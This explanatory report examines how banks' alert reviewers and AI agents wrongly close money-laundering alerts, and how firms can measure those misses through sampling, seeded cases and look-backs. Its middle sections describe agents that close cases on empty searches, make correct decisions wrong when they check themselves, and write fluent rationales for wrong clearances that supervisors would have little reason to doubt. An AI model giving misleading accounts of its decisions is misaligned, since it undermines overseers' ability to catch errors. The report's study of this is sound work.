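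Searching less is sometimes reasonable. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support found breast cancer more accurately while spending less time on the parts of the breast that did not look suspicious. Similarly, a reviewer who trusts a good recommendation can save time for harder alerts. But searching less is harmful when the recommendation is wrong, and reviewers can't know in advance when that will be.

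The contrast between closing and escalating is less clear in other experiments. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which carried false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both with and without it. So false alarms can also sway people, at least when they are new to the work. Many first-level alert reviewers are relatively junior, and they might follow wrong advice to escalate as well as wrong advice to close.

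Explicit advice seems to mislead experts more than a stray mark does. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 per cent for inexperienced ones. These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice, so part of the gap reflects how much the correct advice helped. Warnings may not be enough to stop people following wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians did so even after hearing that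 the system was unreliable.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Perhaps people more readily accept errors that favour the less drastic action. If so, reviewers may be more likely to accept a wrong recommendation to close an alert than a wrong recommendation to report a customer to the authorities.

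Two differences between alerts and mammograms work in opposite directions. First, an alert exists because a rule has already flagged something, whereas a mammogram without marks contains no warning. A recommendation to close the alert conflicts with that flag, which might encourage a closer look, although reviewers know that the flags are nearly always wrong. Second, "close this alert" is a definite instruction, which may influence reviewers more than a missing mark does. Nobody has tested how reviewers balance these two influences.

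A drafted rationale could make agreement even easier. To override it, the reviewer must find a flaw in a plausible explanation and then write a different one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people rely more on a machine, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Writing an escalation takes more effort than accepting a drafted closure note, but any effect of this on reviewers' decisions is also inferred. Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues did find that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on decision software, and alert reviewers often face both.

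### When reviewers reject good advice

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Researchers have found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes may stop using it even when it is more accurate than they are. Some knowingly give up accuracy to keep control over the result.

Overriding correct recommendations to escalate can be as harmful as automation bias. Suppose a bank's reviewers keep open 30 of the 75 reportable alerts that the tool wrongly recommended closing, but close 60 of the 400 that it rightly recommended escalating. They keep 370 reportable alerts open, when following every recommendation would have kept 400 open. Auditors who looked only at the 30 corrected errors would conclude that human review was making the system safer.

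Whether reviewers are more prone to automation bias or aversion depends partly on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where people could in principle establish the facts, such as whether an aircraft has a fault. Studies of aversion mostly involve forecasts, such as a student's future grades. Alert review looks more like diagnosis, because the reviewer judges whether past transactions have a reasonable explanation. That suggests automation bias is the greater risk, and the bank interviews found no aversion. But a small set of interviews during a trial can't rule out distrust that develops later.

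A reviewer can be right to reject a sound score. The call screeners turned down about a third of the flagged cases, and some of these decisions may have been sensible because the score left out facts such as whether the family had recently been investigated. A bank reviewer may likewise know that an investigator examined the same deposits last month and found proof of the company's sales in Chicago.

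Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of American courts in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. If alert reviewers did something similar, they could treat two customers with the same transactions and recommendation differently because of their names or nationalities. No one seems to have published data on whether this happens in banks.

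The way alerts move through a bank could produce both automation bias and aversion in the same reviewer. Of the 600 alerts that the tool recommends escalating, 200 prove groundless, and the reviewer may hear about these from the investigators who spent time on them. The reviewer gets no such feedback on the 75 wrong recommendations to close, because no one investigates those alerts after closure. Experiments in other fields support the idea that people lose trust in advice when they see it fail. If this holds for alert reviewers, experience will make them doubt the tool when it recommends escalating and believe it when it recommends closing. A bank could test this prediction by tracking how often reviewers override each kind of recommendation as they gain experience with the tool.

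## How well do AI agents decide alerts on their own?

Some AI agents now close alerts without giving a human reviewer the chance to reject a wrong decision. At a demonstration day held by Liminal, a market-intelligence firm, several vendors showed agents that investigate alerts and close the false positives themselves. Liminal concluded that such products were already in live use. There is little evidence on how many alerts they close that should have been reported. The main test on anti-money-laundering alerts comes from a company that sells agents, and the more detailed experiments concern payment fraud, network security and stolen cryptocurrency.

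### From the alert to the decision

An agent's language model works in a loop. It receives the alert and a list of tools, such as a search that returns an account's transactions between two dates. The model requests a search, ordinary software runs it, and the model uses the result to choose its next request. The loop ends when the model issues a decision or reaches the limit on rounds.

For the produce company, the agent would start with the nine deposits and the customer's profile. It might then fetch the outgoing payments, find the wire, look up the textile manufacturer and check for earlier alerts. It would compare its findings with the bank's written procedure, which might call for escalation when nothing on file explains cash from distant cities. Finally, it would write a rationale and close or escalate the alert. It could go wrong by never requesting the outgoing payments, or by finding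 the wire and accepting it as an ordinary payment to a supplier.

Products differ in how much of alert review they leave to people. An analyst report hosted by Unit21, a vendor, describes several levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent works only when a reviewer asks it to. At higher levels, it reviews every alert and may recommend a decision, but a person decides. At the highest, it closes alerts itself within limits the bank sets. The report advises banks to choose the level separately for each queue and risk tier.

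*FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (The Paypers, 2026) describes an agent from the banking-software company FIS that needs an analyst to confirm every closure. The agent first compares an alert with the customer's type, past activity and expected behaviour. FIS designed it to distinguish a seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits kept deliberately below the reporting threshold. It links each statement to a source record.

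### L1 AML Bench

In December 2026, Bretton AI, which sells AI services for banks' compliance work, released a test of first-level alert review called L1 AML Bench. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports the results for 14 leading models on 79 cases. A model passed a case only if it made the correct escalation decision and produced an accurate record that a bank could defend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 43 per cent of cases. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 40 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37, GPT-6 Astra 34 and GPT-6.1 Sol 33. With only 79 cases, chance could move any of these scores by about 11 percentage points either way, so the order may not reflect real differences between the models.

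The pass rate understates how often the models decided correctly. They matched human analysts' decisions in 65 per cent of attempts, but only 28 per cent passed, because a pass also required adequate reasoning and documentation. More than half of the matching decisions were inadequately reasoned or documented. The 65 per cent figure is more relevant to wrongful closures, because a badly documented escalation still reaches an investigator.

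The 65 per cent score is hard to judge because Randall does not report how many of the 79 cases called for escalation. A model that closed every case would score 50 per cent if half of them did, and 90 per cent if only one in ten did. For the same reason, the figure can't be applied directly to a bank's queue. But if an agent made the wrong decision on 35 per cent of reportable alerts and 35 per cent of the rest, then at the produce company's bank it would close 175 of the 500 reportable alerts a month and needlessly escalate 3,325 others. The bank's hypothetical triage model closed about as many alerts in total, but only 25 of them were reportable. Bretton's cases may be harder than those in an ordinary queue, however, since every model failed the same 24.

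Randall also reports that eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they wrongly flagged innocent activity. This is weak evidence that models lean towards closing cases, because eight out of 14 is barely more than half. The comparison also depends on the mix of cases, because a test with many cases that need escalation gives a model more chances to miss one.

The average pass rate fell to 13 per cent on cases with ten or more counterparties. A funnel account can easily involve that many people. Long cases also give a model more facts to record wrongly, so the fall may not be entirely due to bad decisions. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70 per cent of wrong decisions came from errors of judgement rather than errors about the data, so giving these models more search tools would probably not help much.

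Because the agent is scored on agreement with analysts, it gets credit for repeating their mistakes, as do triage models tested on reviewers' old decisions. Analysts also disagree with each other, so no agent could agree with all of them. The score would be easier to interpret if a second group of analysts had decided the same 79 cases, but Randall reports no such comparison.

Bretton has a commercial interest in the result, though it is not obvious whether high or low scores would help it more. In February, Bretton AI (2026) had written that AI workflows "excel at automating high-volume, repetitive L1 alert reviews", which is hard to reconcile with a best score of 43 per cent. But low scores for general-purpose models could persuade banks to buy a specialist product built around those models. Randall does not give a score for Bretton's own agents on the same cases, which is the score a customer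 would most want.

A separate test points to a similar error rate. Cove Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, tested models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. The best model got one in three risk ratings wrong, according to *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* (O'Donoghue, 2026). Rating a risk is a different task from closing an alert, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence.

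### Eight reversed verdicts

An agent usually reviews an alert after a simpler model has scored it, so a bank should ask whether the agent improves on that score. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested this on PaySim, a synthetic set of about 6.4 million mobile-money transactions. A classifier gave each transaction a fraud score between 0 and 1. Sharma then gave 60 transactions with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent, to an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model much less capable than today's best models.

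The agent had four sources of evidence:

- the details of the transaction
- the classifier's score and the five features that had moved it most
- the links between the sender, the recipient and other accounts
- the distance between the transaction and the nearest past examples of fraud and of legitimate activity, where a smaller distance means a closer resemblance

It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", and write a rationale.

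The classifier alone, counting any score of at least 0.5 as fraud, was right in 43 of the 60 cases, and the agent was right in 39. They disagreed on eight cases, all of which the classifier had marked as fraud and the agent had not. In these eight cases, the agent correctly cleared two legitimate transactions and wrongly cleared six frauds, a fifth of all the frauds in the sample.

A split of six to two could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that agents are generally worse than classifiers. Its transcripts are more useful because they show how the agent went wrong. In one case, the classifier gave a score of 0.677 to a large fraudulent withdrawal from an account that had a zero opening balance and had received money from nine different senders. The agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders might be suspicious, but it chose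 "not fraud" because the nearest legitimate example was closer (at a distance of 0.014) than the nearest fraudulent one (0.072).

The agent gave the same reason in all eight reversals. This reasoning can miss funnel accounts because launderers choose businesses whose cash deposits look normal. The produce company's account probably looks more like an honest wholesaler's than like most accounts the bank has reported. In a real bank, some of the supposedly legitimate examples would also be alerts that reviewers had closed by mistake.

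The agent never answered "escalate", even though Sharma had selected the cases because the classifier's output on them was uncertain. It also often wrote a coherent rationale for a wrong reversal, so a supervisor who judged the closure notes by how well they read would have had little reason to question them. Torres and colleagues also warn that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. They try to limit this problem by tying the model's output to retrieved evidence.

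### Empty searches and second looks

Companies also use software to flag possible attacks on their computers. As in a bank, most of these alerts are false alarms, and a first-level analyst closes or escalates each one. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 such alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. Each agent had to search the surrounding records for its own evidence. The five designs missed between 40 and 70 per cent of the attack alerts.

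Those rates are weak evidence of how agents would perform at a bank. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no false alarms, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alerts. The agents did not have that information, and their miss rates mostly reflect how they handled one kind of alert repeatedly. The ways they failed are more likely to carry over to banks, because they concern how an agent treats evidence, but this is an inference from a different job.

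The agents often treated an empty search as a reason to close an alert. When their searches for surrounding activity returned nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts. An agent at a bank might search the news for the produce company, find nothing, and count that in the company's favour, although few newspapers write about small wholesalers. It might also search for outgoing payments in the wrong week and conclude that there were none.

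Agents became less accurate overall when asked to check their own work. In one design, the agent reviewed and revised its decisions, correcting 16 errors but making 79 correct decisions wrong. In another, the agent wrote and answered its own checking questions, correcting 25 errors but making 132 correct decisions wrong. Tsegai and colleagues found that the agents often reinterpreted evidence they already had instead of looking for more. A bank that simply tells its agent to double-check each closure could therefore make its decisions less accurate.

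The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though a closed alert may never be reviewed again. They ran about the same number of searches in both cases, and four of the five designs retrieved fewer records before closing. By the decision rule given earlier, a bank that considers a miss worse than a needless escalation should want more investigation before closing than before escalating.

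The same language model can make fewer of these errors in a different design. Tsegai and colleagues used it to build an agent that had to defend each proposed decision against a separate challenger and needed stronger evidence to close an alert. It missed 3 per cent of the attack alerts and escalated 18 per cent of all alerts, compared with 9 to 14 per cent for the other designs. The two web-server rules may also make this result look more general than it is.

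### Following stolen cryptocurrency

Agents do better when they know a crime has taken place and only have to follow the money. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 24 cryptocurrency security incidents and about 5 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger.

The agent starts with an average of 14 transfers that belong to the case. It can look up an account's incoming and outgoing payments, or search for where someone swapped one currency for another, split a sum or merged several. When it stops, it submits a list of the transfers it has classified as part of the case. The researchers compare this list with the labels from earlier studies of the same incidents.

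Fu and colleagues' agent, using GPT-6 Astra, averaged 81 per cent precision, meaning that about four in five of the transfers it submitted were relevant. Its searches reached about 85 per cent of the relevant transfers, including any it found but did not submit. Each incident counts equally in these averages, although the smallest has 32 transfers and the largest 2.6 million.

The same model passed only 34 per cent of the cases in L1 AML Bench. The two scores measure different things, but the gap fits Bretton's finding that most wrong decisions were errors of judgement. An agent that traces stolen funds doesn't have to decide whether anything is wrong, and it can't close the case as innocent. It can also follow money from one account to the next within the transfers loaded for its case, whereas the produce company's bank can't see what the textile manufacturer does with the money. A good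 result on AMLBench suggests that an agent could gather evidence well for an investigator, but it isn't evidence that the agent would have escalated the alert.

### What banks and vendors report

Starling, a British bank, claims more for its agent than most. According to The Paypers, the agent receives an alert from the bank's transaction monitoring, investigates it, writes the audit trail and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. Starling built the agent into its core banking system, so it can read account data directly instead of waiting for other systems.

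Starling has not disclosed how much people review the agent's decisions. If someone confirms every closure, the risk is automation bias, which studies have found in people who work with software. If nobody reviews the closures, alerts are closed automatically, and only later checks could find a mistake. Starling has also not disclosed its alert volumes, its false-positive rates, or whether the agent runs on another company's language model.

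The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, has fined the bank £28,959,426 for failings in sanctions screening and for repeatedly opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. Those failings came before the agent and involved other systems, but one was that the bank had no formal method for testing and calibrating its screening software. Test results for the agent would therefore be especially useful.

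Other firms mostly report time saved. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The consultancy McKinsey says it has seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40 per cent, and estimates that agents could reduce human effort in these investigations by 30 to 50 per cent (The Tribune, *Agentic AI can cut banks' transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*). It expects people to keep responsibility for decisions. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the FIS agent, projects a cut of more than 90 per cent in first-level review time, but it based this on the agent's expected capabilities, not on measurements from live use.

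None of these figures measures missed cases. At 17 seconds per alert, the produce company's bank could process its 10,000 monthly alerts in about 47 hours of computing, compared with 4,000 hours of staff time. The computing time would be the same whether the agent escalated all 500 reportable alerts or none. Wrongly closing alerts can even increase the time saved, because the bank skips a long investigation each time.

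Outside validation could fill the gap if the validators published their findings. The accounting firm Kaufman Rossin examined Bretton's agents, including their accuracy, stability and traceability, and its reviewer praised the requirement for human review before final decisions. The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents* gives no error rates from the firm's examination.

Vendors' claims also often combine different kinds of alert. A name-screening alert arises when a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list, on a list of politically exposed people (those in prominent public positions) or in adverse news. The reviewer mainly has to establish whether the two are the same person, and a date of birth may settle it. For a transaction alert, the reviewer must decide whether a pattern of payments has a reasonable explanation, and no single document settles that for the produce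 company. Castellum.AI claims in *Explainable AI Agents for AML Alerts* that its agent cuts time on first-level alerts by an average of 83 per cent, but it tuned the agent to sanctions, politically exposed people, adverse news and other risk categories. A bank should not expect the same result on funnel accounts. FNBO's figure covers sanctions, fraud and laundering alerts together, so it may hide large differences between them.

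### Consistency, records and tiredness

Supporters argue that agents treat similar alerts alike, keep full records and don't get tired, but the evidence for consistency is mixed. In KYBench, a test by the vendor Taktile (2026), agents searched for adverse news about 47 real businesses. Their findings were consistent across identical runs 83 per cent of the time, which Taktile considers comparable to the agreement between senior analysts on the same cases. Agents are therefore not automatically more consistent than people, at least on this task. When they are consistent, they also repeat their mistakes, as in Sharma's eight reversals.

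The case that agents keep better records is stronger. In the same test, experts scored the quality of the agents' evidence at 14.6 out of 20, compared with 13.5 for human analysts. McKinsey says that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when checked against predefined lists. But a closure note could cover the customer's profile, the nine deposits and the wire, and still reach the wrong conclusion. L1 AML Bench had a stricter standard, and fewer than half of the models' correct decisions met it. The log of an agent's searches may be more valuable than its written note, because it lets an auditor see whether the agent opened the outgoing payments.

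Bretton AI's *AI-native managed services for AML* claims that its service checks the quality of every case, while ordinary outsourcing firms sample 5 to 15 per cent. Checking every case helps only if the checks can find errors. If another language model checks the agent's work from the same evidence, it could repeat the agent's mistakes, as happened when agents reviewed their own work in the security study.

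An agent doesn't tire as people do, so it can start its thousandth alert of the day as freshly as its first. This advantage may be smaller than it appears, because the research on people found only limited evidence that tiredness itself causes missed cases. An agent can still pick up reviewers' old habits from past closures. It can also face a version of closure pressure. Every search costs money, so a bank may limit the number of search rounds or the spending on each alert. An agent that reaches the limit before it finds the relevant wire transfer has incomplete evidence, as does a reviewer who runs out of time.

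## How can a firm find the matches it has closed by mistake?

Each month the triage model at the produce company's bank closes 25 reportable alerts among 6,000, and nothing in the ordinary records distinguishes them from the rest. The bank has to look for them itself, because outsiders are unlikely to point them out. Someone who loses money to card fraud complains to the bank, but *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes that laundering has no direct victims and can therefore go undetected for longer.

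The Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) found that the Dutch anti-money-laundering system involves many intrusive checks, but that little is known about whether they work and little is done to find out. There is also little evidence on methods for finding matches closed by mistake. Most of it comes from enforcement cases, industry guidance and tests on synthetic data, so many of the figures below are calculations for the invented bank.

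### Measures that leave out the misses

A bank can easily count the alerts it closes and the minutes it spends on each, but neither number depends on whether the closures were right. Yield, the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirm, can barely change even when the model closes reportable alerts by mistake. Of the 4,000 alerts that the bank's model leaves open, 475 are reportable, so the yield is 11.9 per cent if reviewers judge them all correctly. Suppose the model also closed the 30 funnel-account alerts that it now leaves open, eight of them reportable. Reviewers would no longer see any funnel-account alerts, but the yield would fall only to 11.8 per cent.

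A higher yield doesn't by itself show that a bank is missing fewer cases, because the bank may be flagging only the most blatant ones. But after the Singapore bank OCBC built the money-mule system mentioned earlier, its yield and its monthly alerts both rose, to 89 per cent and 302. The system therefore probably caught many mules that the old rules would have missed.

It is much less clear how many mules the new system still misses. Each week it scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and analysts can investigate about 100. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports a recall of 82 per cent, but the researchers calculated it only from cases that someone had reviewed. Over four weeks, analysts reviewed 400 cases and confirmed about 356 mules. (The paper doesn't explain why this is more than the 302 alerts a month it reports elsewhere.) Nobody investigated the other 100,000 or so cases, so nobody knows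 how many involved mules. If one in 200 did, to take an invented figure, the bank missed about 500 more mules and its true recall was at most 42 per cent.

### How many closures to sample

A firm can look for mistaken closures by investigating a random sample of its closed alerts. Some banks already do something similar. At the European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, a dedicated team checked the alerts that the model had closed. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* (August 2026) describes business and compliance teams checking automatic closures at random. Neither source reports how many alerts the teams checked or how many mistakes they found.

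The size of the sample matters a great deal. Let m be the miss rate, the share of closed alerts that were reportable. A randomly drawn closure is correct with probability 1 − m, so n of them are all correct with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one miss, the bank needs that probability to be 5 per cent, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

With 25 misses in 6,000 closures, m is about 0.4 per cent and n is about 718. If the bank wants to find at least one of the 12 funnel accounts, n is about 1,497. (The formula treats every draw as if it came from the full 6,000. Because the bank won't draw the same alert twice, the exact figures are slightly lower, at 677 and 1,325.)

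A monthly sample of 100 has only a 34 per cent chance of including a miss, so the bank would usually find nothing wrong and might conclude that the model was safe. But a sample of 100 with no misses rules out only miss rates above about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At a 3 per cent miss rate, the model would be closing 177 reportable alerts a month, and its recall would be 73 per cent.

Finding one miss is also easier than measuring how many there are. A sample of 718 would contain three misses on average. If the bank found exactly three, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 73 misses in the month's closures, or a recall of 99 to 87 per cent. The Dutch Banking Association warns that analysts' time is scarce, so samples tend to be small and their margins of error large.

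A bank can combine samples from several months. If it checks 100 closures every month and the miss rate stays the same, it has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one miss within a year. By then, though, the model will have closed about 300 reportable alerts.

### Sampling by typology

The bank can find misses with much less work by sampling its 120 closed funnel-account alerts separately. If it reviews 30 of them, it has about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 12 misses. This takes 12 hours at 24 minutes per alert, the bank's average before it introduced the model. Looking for the same misses with a random sample of 1,497 from all closures takes about 600 hours.

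The sample of 30 would contain three misses on average. Finding three would be consistent with about 4 to 30 misses among the 120 closures. The model left eight reportable funnel-account alerts open, so its recall for this typology would be between 21 and 67 per cent. This estimate is imprecise but still useful, because the whole range is well below the 95 per cent that the bank sees for all alerts together.

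If the bank samples some groups more heavily than others, it has to allow for that when it estimates the total. Suppose it also reviews 450 of the other 5,880 closures and finds one miss. The correct estimate scales up each group separately:

(120 × 3/30) + (5,880 × 1/450) = 12 + 13 = 25

Pooling the results would give four misses in 480 alerts. Applying that rate to all 6,000 closures would give an estimate of 50 misses, twice the true number.

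Funnel accounts are easy to sample because the alert names the rule that raised it. Other typologies are harder to sample because they may set off several rules, or a rule with a much broader purpose. The Dutch Banking Association advises banks to have analysts assign each missed case to a laundering risk by hand, and to check that no single risk makes up a disproportionate share of the misses. The model's explanation won't help with this, because a score low enough to close the alert doesn't properly reflect the suspicious behaviour. The bank should also keep some of its sample fully random, since it can't set up a group for a typology it hasn't thought of.

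### When the second reviewer is also wrong

All these figures assume that the second reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that this reviewer fails to recognise a third of the misses. The chance of finding at least one then falls:

| Sample | Looking for | Reviewer always right | Reviewer misses a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of all 6,000 closures | Any miss | 34% | 24% |
| 718 of all 6,000 closures | Any miss | 95% | 86% |
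| 1,497 of all 6,000 closures | A funnel account | 95% | 86% |
| 30 of 120 funnel-account closures | A funnel account | 97% | 90% |

To get back to 95 per cent, the random samples must be half as large again, at about 1,077 and 2,245. But a larger sample doesn't correct the estimate of the number of misses. An average sample of 30 would contain three misses, but the reviewer would recognise only two, so the bank would estimate eight misses among the 120 closures instead of 12.

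A reviewer can also mistake correct closures for misses. In the sample of 718, about 715 closures are correct. If the reviewer wrongly objects to 1 per cent of them, the bank will record about seven false misses, more than twice the number of real ones. The bank should therefore investigate each apparent miss fully before counting it. According to the Dutch Banking Association, sampled cases often get a shortened review, for example one in which nobody contacts the customer.

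A second reviewer who sees the original decision is more likely to agree with a mistake. In blind double review, two people decide the same alert without seeing each other's decision, the model's score or any drafted rationale. The bank should mix in alerts that the first reviewer or the model kept open, so that the second reviewer can't assume every alert was closed.

If the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, their results also indicate how many cases both missed. Suppose both review the same large batch. Each finds 60 reportable alerts, and 45 of these are the same, so together they have found 75. The second reviewer found 45 of the first reviewer's 60, or three-quarters. If that is also the second reviewer's recall for the whole batch, the 60 alerts that reviewer found are three-quarters of the total:

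estimated total = (60 × 60) / 45 = 80

The bank can infer that both reviewers missed about five. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

But alert reviewers' mistakes are probably not independent. They may have had the same training and accept "cash-intensive business" as an explanation for the same deposits. Suppose the batch also contained 20 funnel accounts that both reviewers always close. Their counts would still be 60, 60 and 45, and the estimate would still be 80, but the true total would be 100. A second reviewer from another team, or one who has investigated funnel accounts, is more likely to reveal a shared mistake than an immediate colleague.

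### Testing below the threshold

Below-threshold testing samples activity just under the alert limit, so it can find activity that never raised an alert, which sampling closures can't do. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a master's thesis written with Rabobank in the Netherlands, gives the example of a rule that raises an alert when a customer forwards more than 90 per cent of a deposit within seven days. Launderers who wait eight days never set it off. To test the limit, the bank would investigate some accounts that forwarded the money after eight, nine or ten days. If many warranted a report, the limit would be too tight, as U.S. Bank's was.

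The same method works for a triage model if the bank samples closures whose scores were just under the cut-off. Misses should be more common there than among closures in general, so the same number of reviews should find more of them. The Dutch Banking Association considers this especially useful for models that monitor all customers. So few customers are suspicious that a random sample of unflagged customers would have to be impractically large.

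Vis compared five strategies for finding the right limit with fewer reviews. She tested them on synthetic data for splitting up cash deposits, unusual profits from derivatives, and payments to high-risk countries. She recommends bisection, which tests a limit in the middle of the possible range, discards the half that the result rules out, and repeats on the other half. It needed the fewest reviews and ended close to the true limit.

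Bisection relies on suspicious activity becoming steadily rarer further below the limit. That is reasonable for deposit size, but it may not hold for a triage model's scores. If the bank retrains its model on its own automatic closures, the typical closed funnel account can score near zero. The bank could then test just below the cut-off every month and never reach these accounts.

Statistical projections have the same weakness. One way to estimate recall is to measure how quickly the share of reportable alerts falls as scores decline, then extend that curve to the scores nobody has sampled. The curve would predict almost no misses near zero, where the model had put the funnel accounts. The bank therefore needs to sample some of its lowest-scoring closures too. The separate sample of 30 funnel-account closures does this without relying on the scores.

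### Look-backs, later reports and police requests

A look-back re-examines old transactions or closed alerts, often because a regulator has demanded it or the bank has found a fault. The new reviewer can use evidence that the first one didn't have. By June, for example, someone re-examining the produce company's March alert could also see the deposits and wires from April and May. Look-backs at U.S. Bank produced its late SARs.

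A bank can do a look-back without reading every file. After the authorities publish a typology, it can search the past year's transactions for that pattern. For funnel accounts, the search might look for cash deposits in at least three distant cities, followed within days by a wire for most of the money. This can find matches in suppressed activity as well as in closed alerts. It misses any scheme that doesn't fit the search, such as an owner spreading deposits across three companies. Any look-back also finds matches late, when the money may be gone.

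Hindsight can make the original decision look worse than it was. If an alert closed in March looks suspicious only because of transactions in April and May, closing it may have been reasonable. The second reviewer should judge the alert on the information available in March when the result will be used to estimate recall, but should use all the information available now to decide whether to report the customer.

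The bank can also pull up a customer's closed alerts whenever it files a SAR on that customer or receives a police request about them. This takes little effort, and the bank may already be doing most of this work. An investigator told Gerlings and Constantiou that the main risk of automatic closure was having to reinvestigate those alerts when they became part of a later case. Logging each of these occasions would give the bank a running list of possible misses. The investigators would have to work out for themselves what had gone wrong, because alerts closed by the model had only a risk score attached, without the written comment a human reviewer would leave.

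Later SARs reveal only the misses that the bank eventually corrects. If the model closes every alert on the produce company, the bank never files a report on it, so nothing prompts a search for earlier mistakes. Police requests can reveal such misses because they may come from evidence outside the bank. OCBC used police seizure orders, along with its analysts' own findings, to identify the mules in its training data.

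Suppose the police ask about 40 customers on whom the bank had reportable alerts, and the bank had already reported 30 of them. That suggests it catches about 75 per cent of such customers. The true figure is lower if the bank's own SARs led the police to some of the 40, because customers it reported are then more likely to be among them. The bank should leave out any request that it can tell its own report prompted.

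### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test alert with a known correct answer, placed in the ordinary queue without the reviewer knowing. Unlike a review of sampled closures, it doesn't depend on a second reviewer's judgement. If the bank seeds 50 funnel-account alerts and reviewers keep 40 open, their recall on these cases is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 66 to 90 per cent. The bank can also attach an incorrect "close" recommendation to some of the cases and measure how often reviewers override it.

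Airports use a version of this called threat image projection. Software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices it. The comparison is useful because airport screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare. The mammography experiment by Evans and colleagues also used seeded cases, and it showed that seeding can measure misses among trained staff doing their real job, at least when the test cases are real and arrive slowly.

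The evidence for banks is weaker. The Dutch Banking Association's methods for measuring missed activity don't include seeded cases, although it recommends that experienced analysts recheck samples of alerts. A convincing fake alert is also harder to make than a convincing fake X-ray image. An invented produce company needs an account history, account-opening documents and plausible counterparties, and a reviewer who searches the company register will find that it doesn't exist.

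The bank could instead disguise a real past case by changing the names and dates. But it can only reuse cases that somebody once recognised, and these may be easier to spot than the ones everybody missed. It could make the test harder by including cases that its reviewers closed the first time and a look-back later found.

The bank also has to decide where the test case enters the process. An alert placed directly in the reviewers' queue tests the reviewers, but not whether the triage model would have closed it. To test the whole process, the bank has to feed in the underlying transactions before the monitoring rules run. It must then remove the case before anyone files a SAR on the fictitious customer.

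Too many seeded cases would distort the result. The 4,000 alerts that reach reviewers contain 475 reportable ones, or about 12 per cent. Adding 50 seeded cases raises that to 13 per cent, which probably makes little difference. Adding 1,000 would raise it to 30 per cent, and reviewers might search more carefully because reportable cases seemed common. The bank would then overestimate how well they normally perform.

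### Estimating misses from past alerts

All these methods need people to investigate more cases. A bank could instead train a model on alerts that people have already reviewed, then use it to estimate how much laundering the bank missed among transactions nobody reviewed. Van de Pol's *Laundromats* (2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this idea for Dutch banks.

Van de Pol interviewed seven specialists about laundering patterns and the rules banks use to detect them. He then used two synthetic sets of 180 million transactions each, one with more laundering than the other. Because the data were synthetic, he knew which transactions were laundering, including those the simulated rules had not flagged. He trained eight types of model on the flagged transactions and compared their estimates with the truth.

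The models greatly underestimated how much laundering was missed. The true false negative rate, meaning the share of laundering that went unflagged, was between 73 and 99 per cent, depending on the setting, while the models estimated between 16 and 65 per cent. Their estimates were especially poor when laundering was rare and when the data came from one bank instead of several. The true rates are for simulated rules, so they don't show that Dutch banks miss this much.

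A likely reason for the underestimates is that the rules selected the transactions the models learned from. Laundering that gets flagged tends to look like what the rules were written to detect, and a model trained on it may not recognise other laundering. The produce company's bank would have a similar problem if it used reviewers' old decisions to estimate how many alerts on funnel accounts its triage model closes. If reviewers had usually closed those alerts too, the estimate would be close to zero. Investigating 30 of the 120 closures would give the bank a better estimate in less than two working days.

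## Which designs reduce wrongful closures, and what do they cost?

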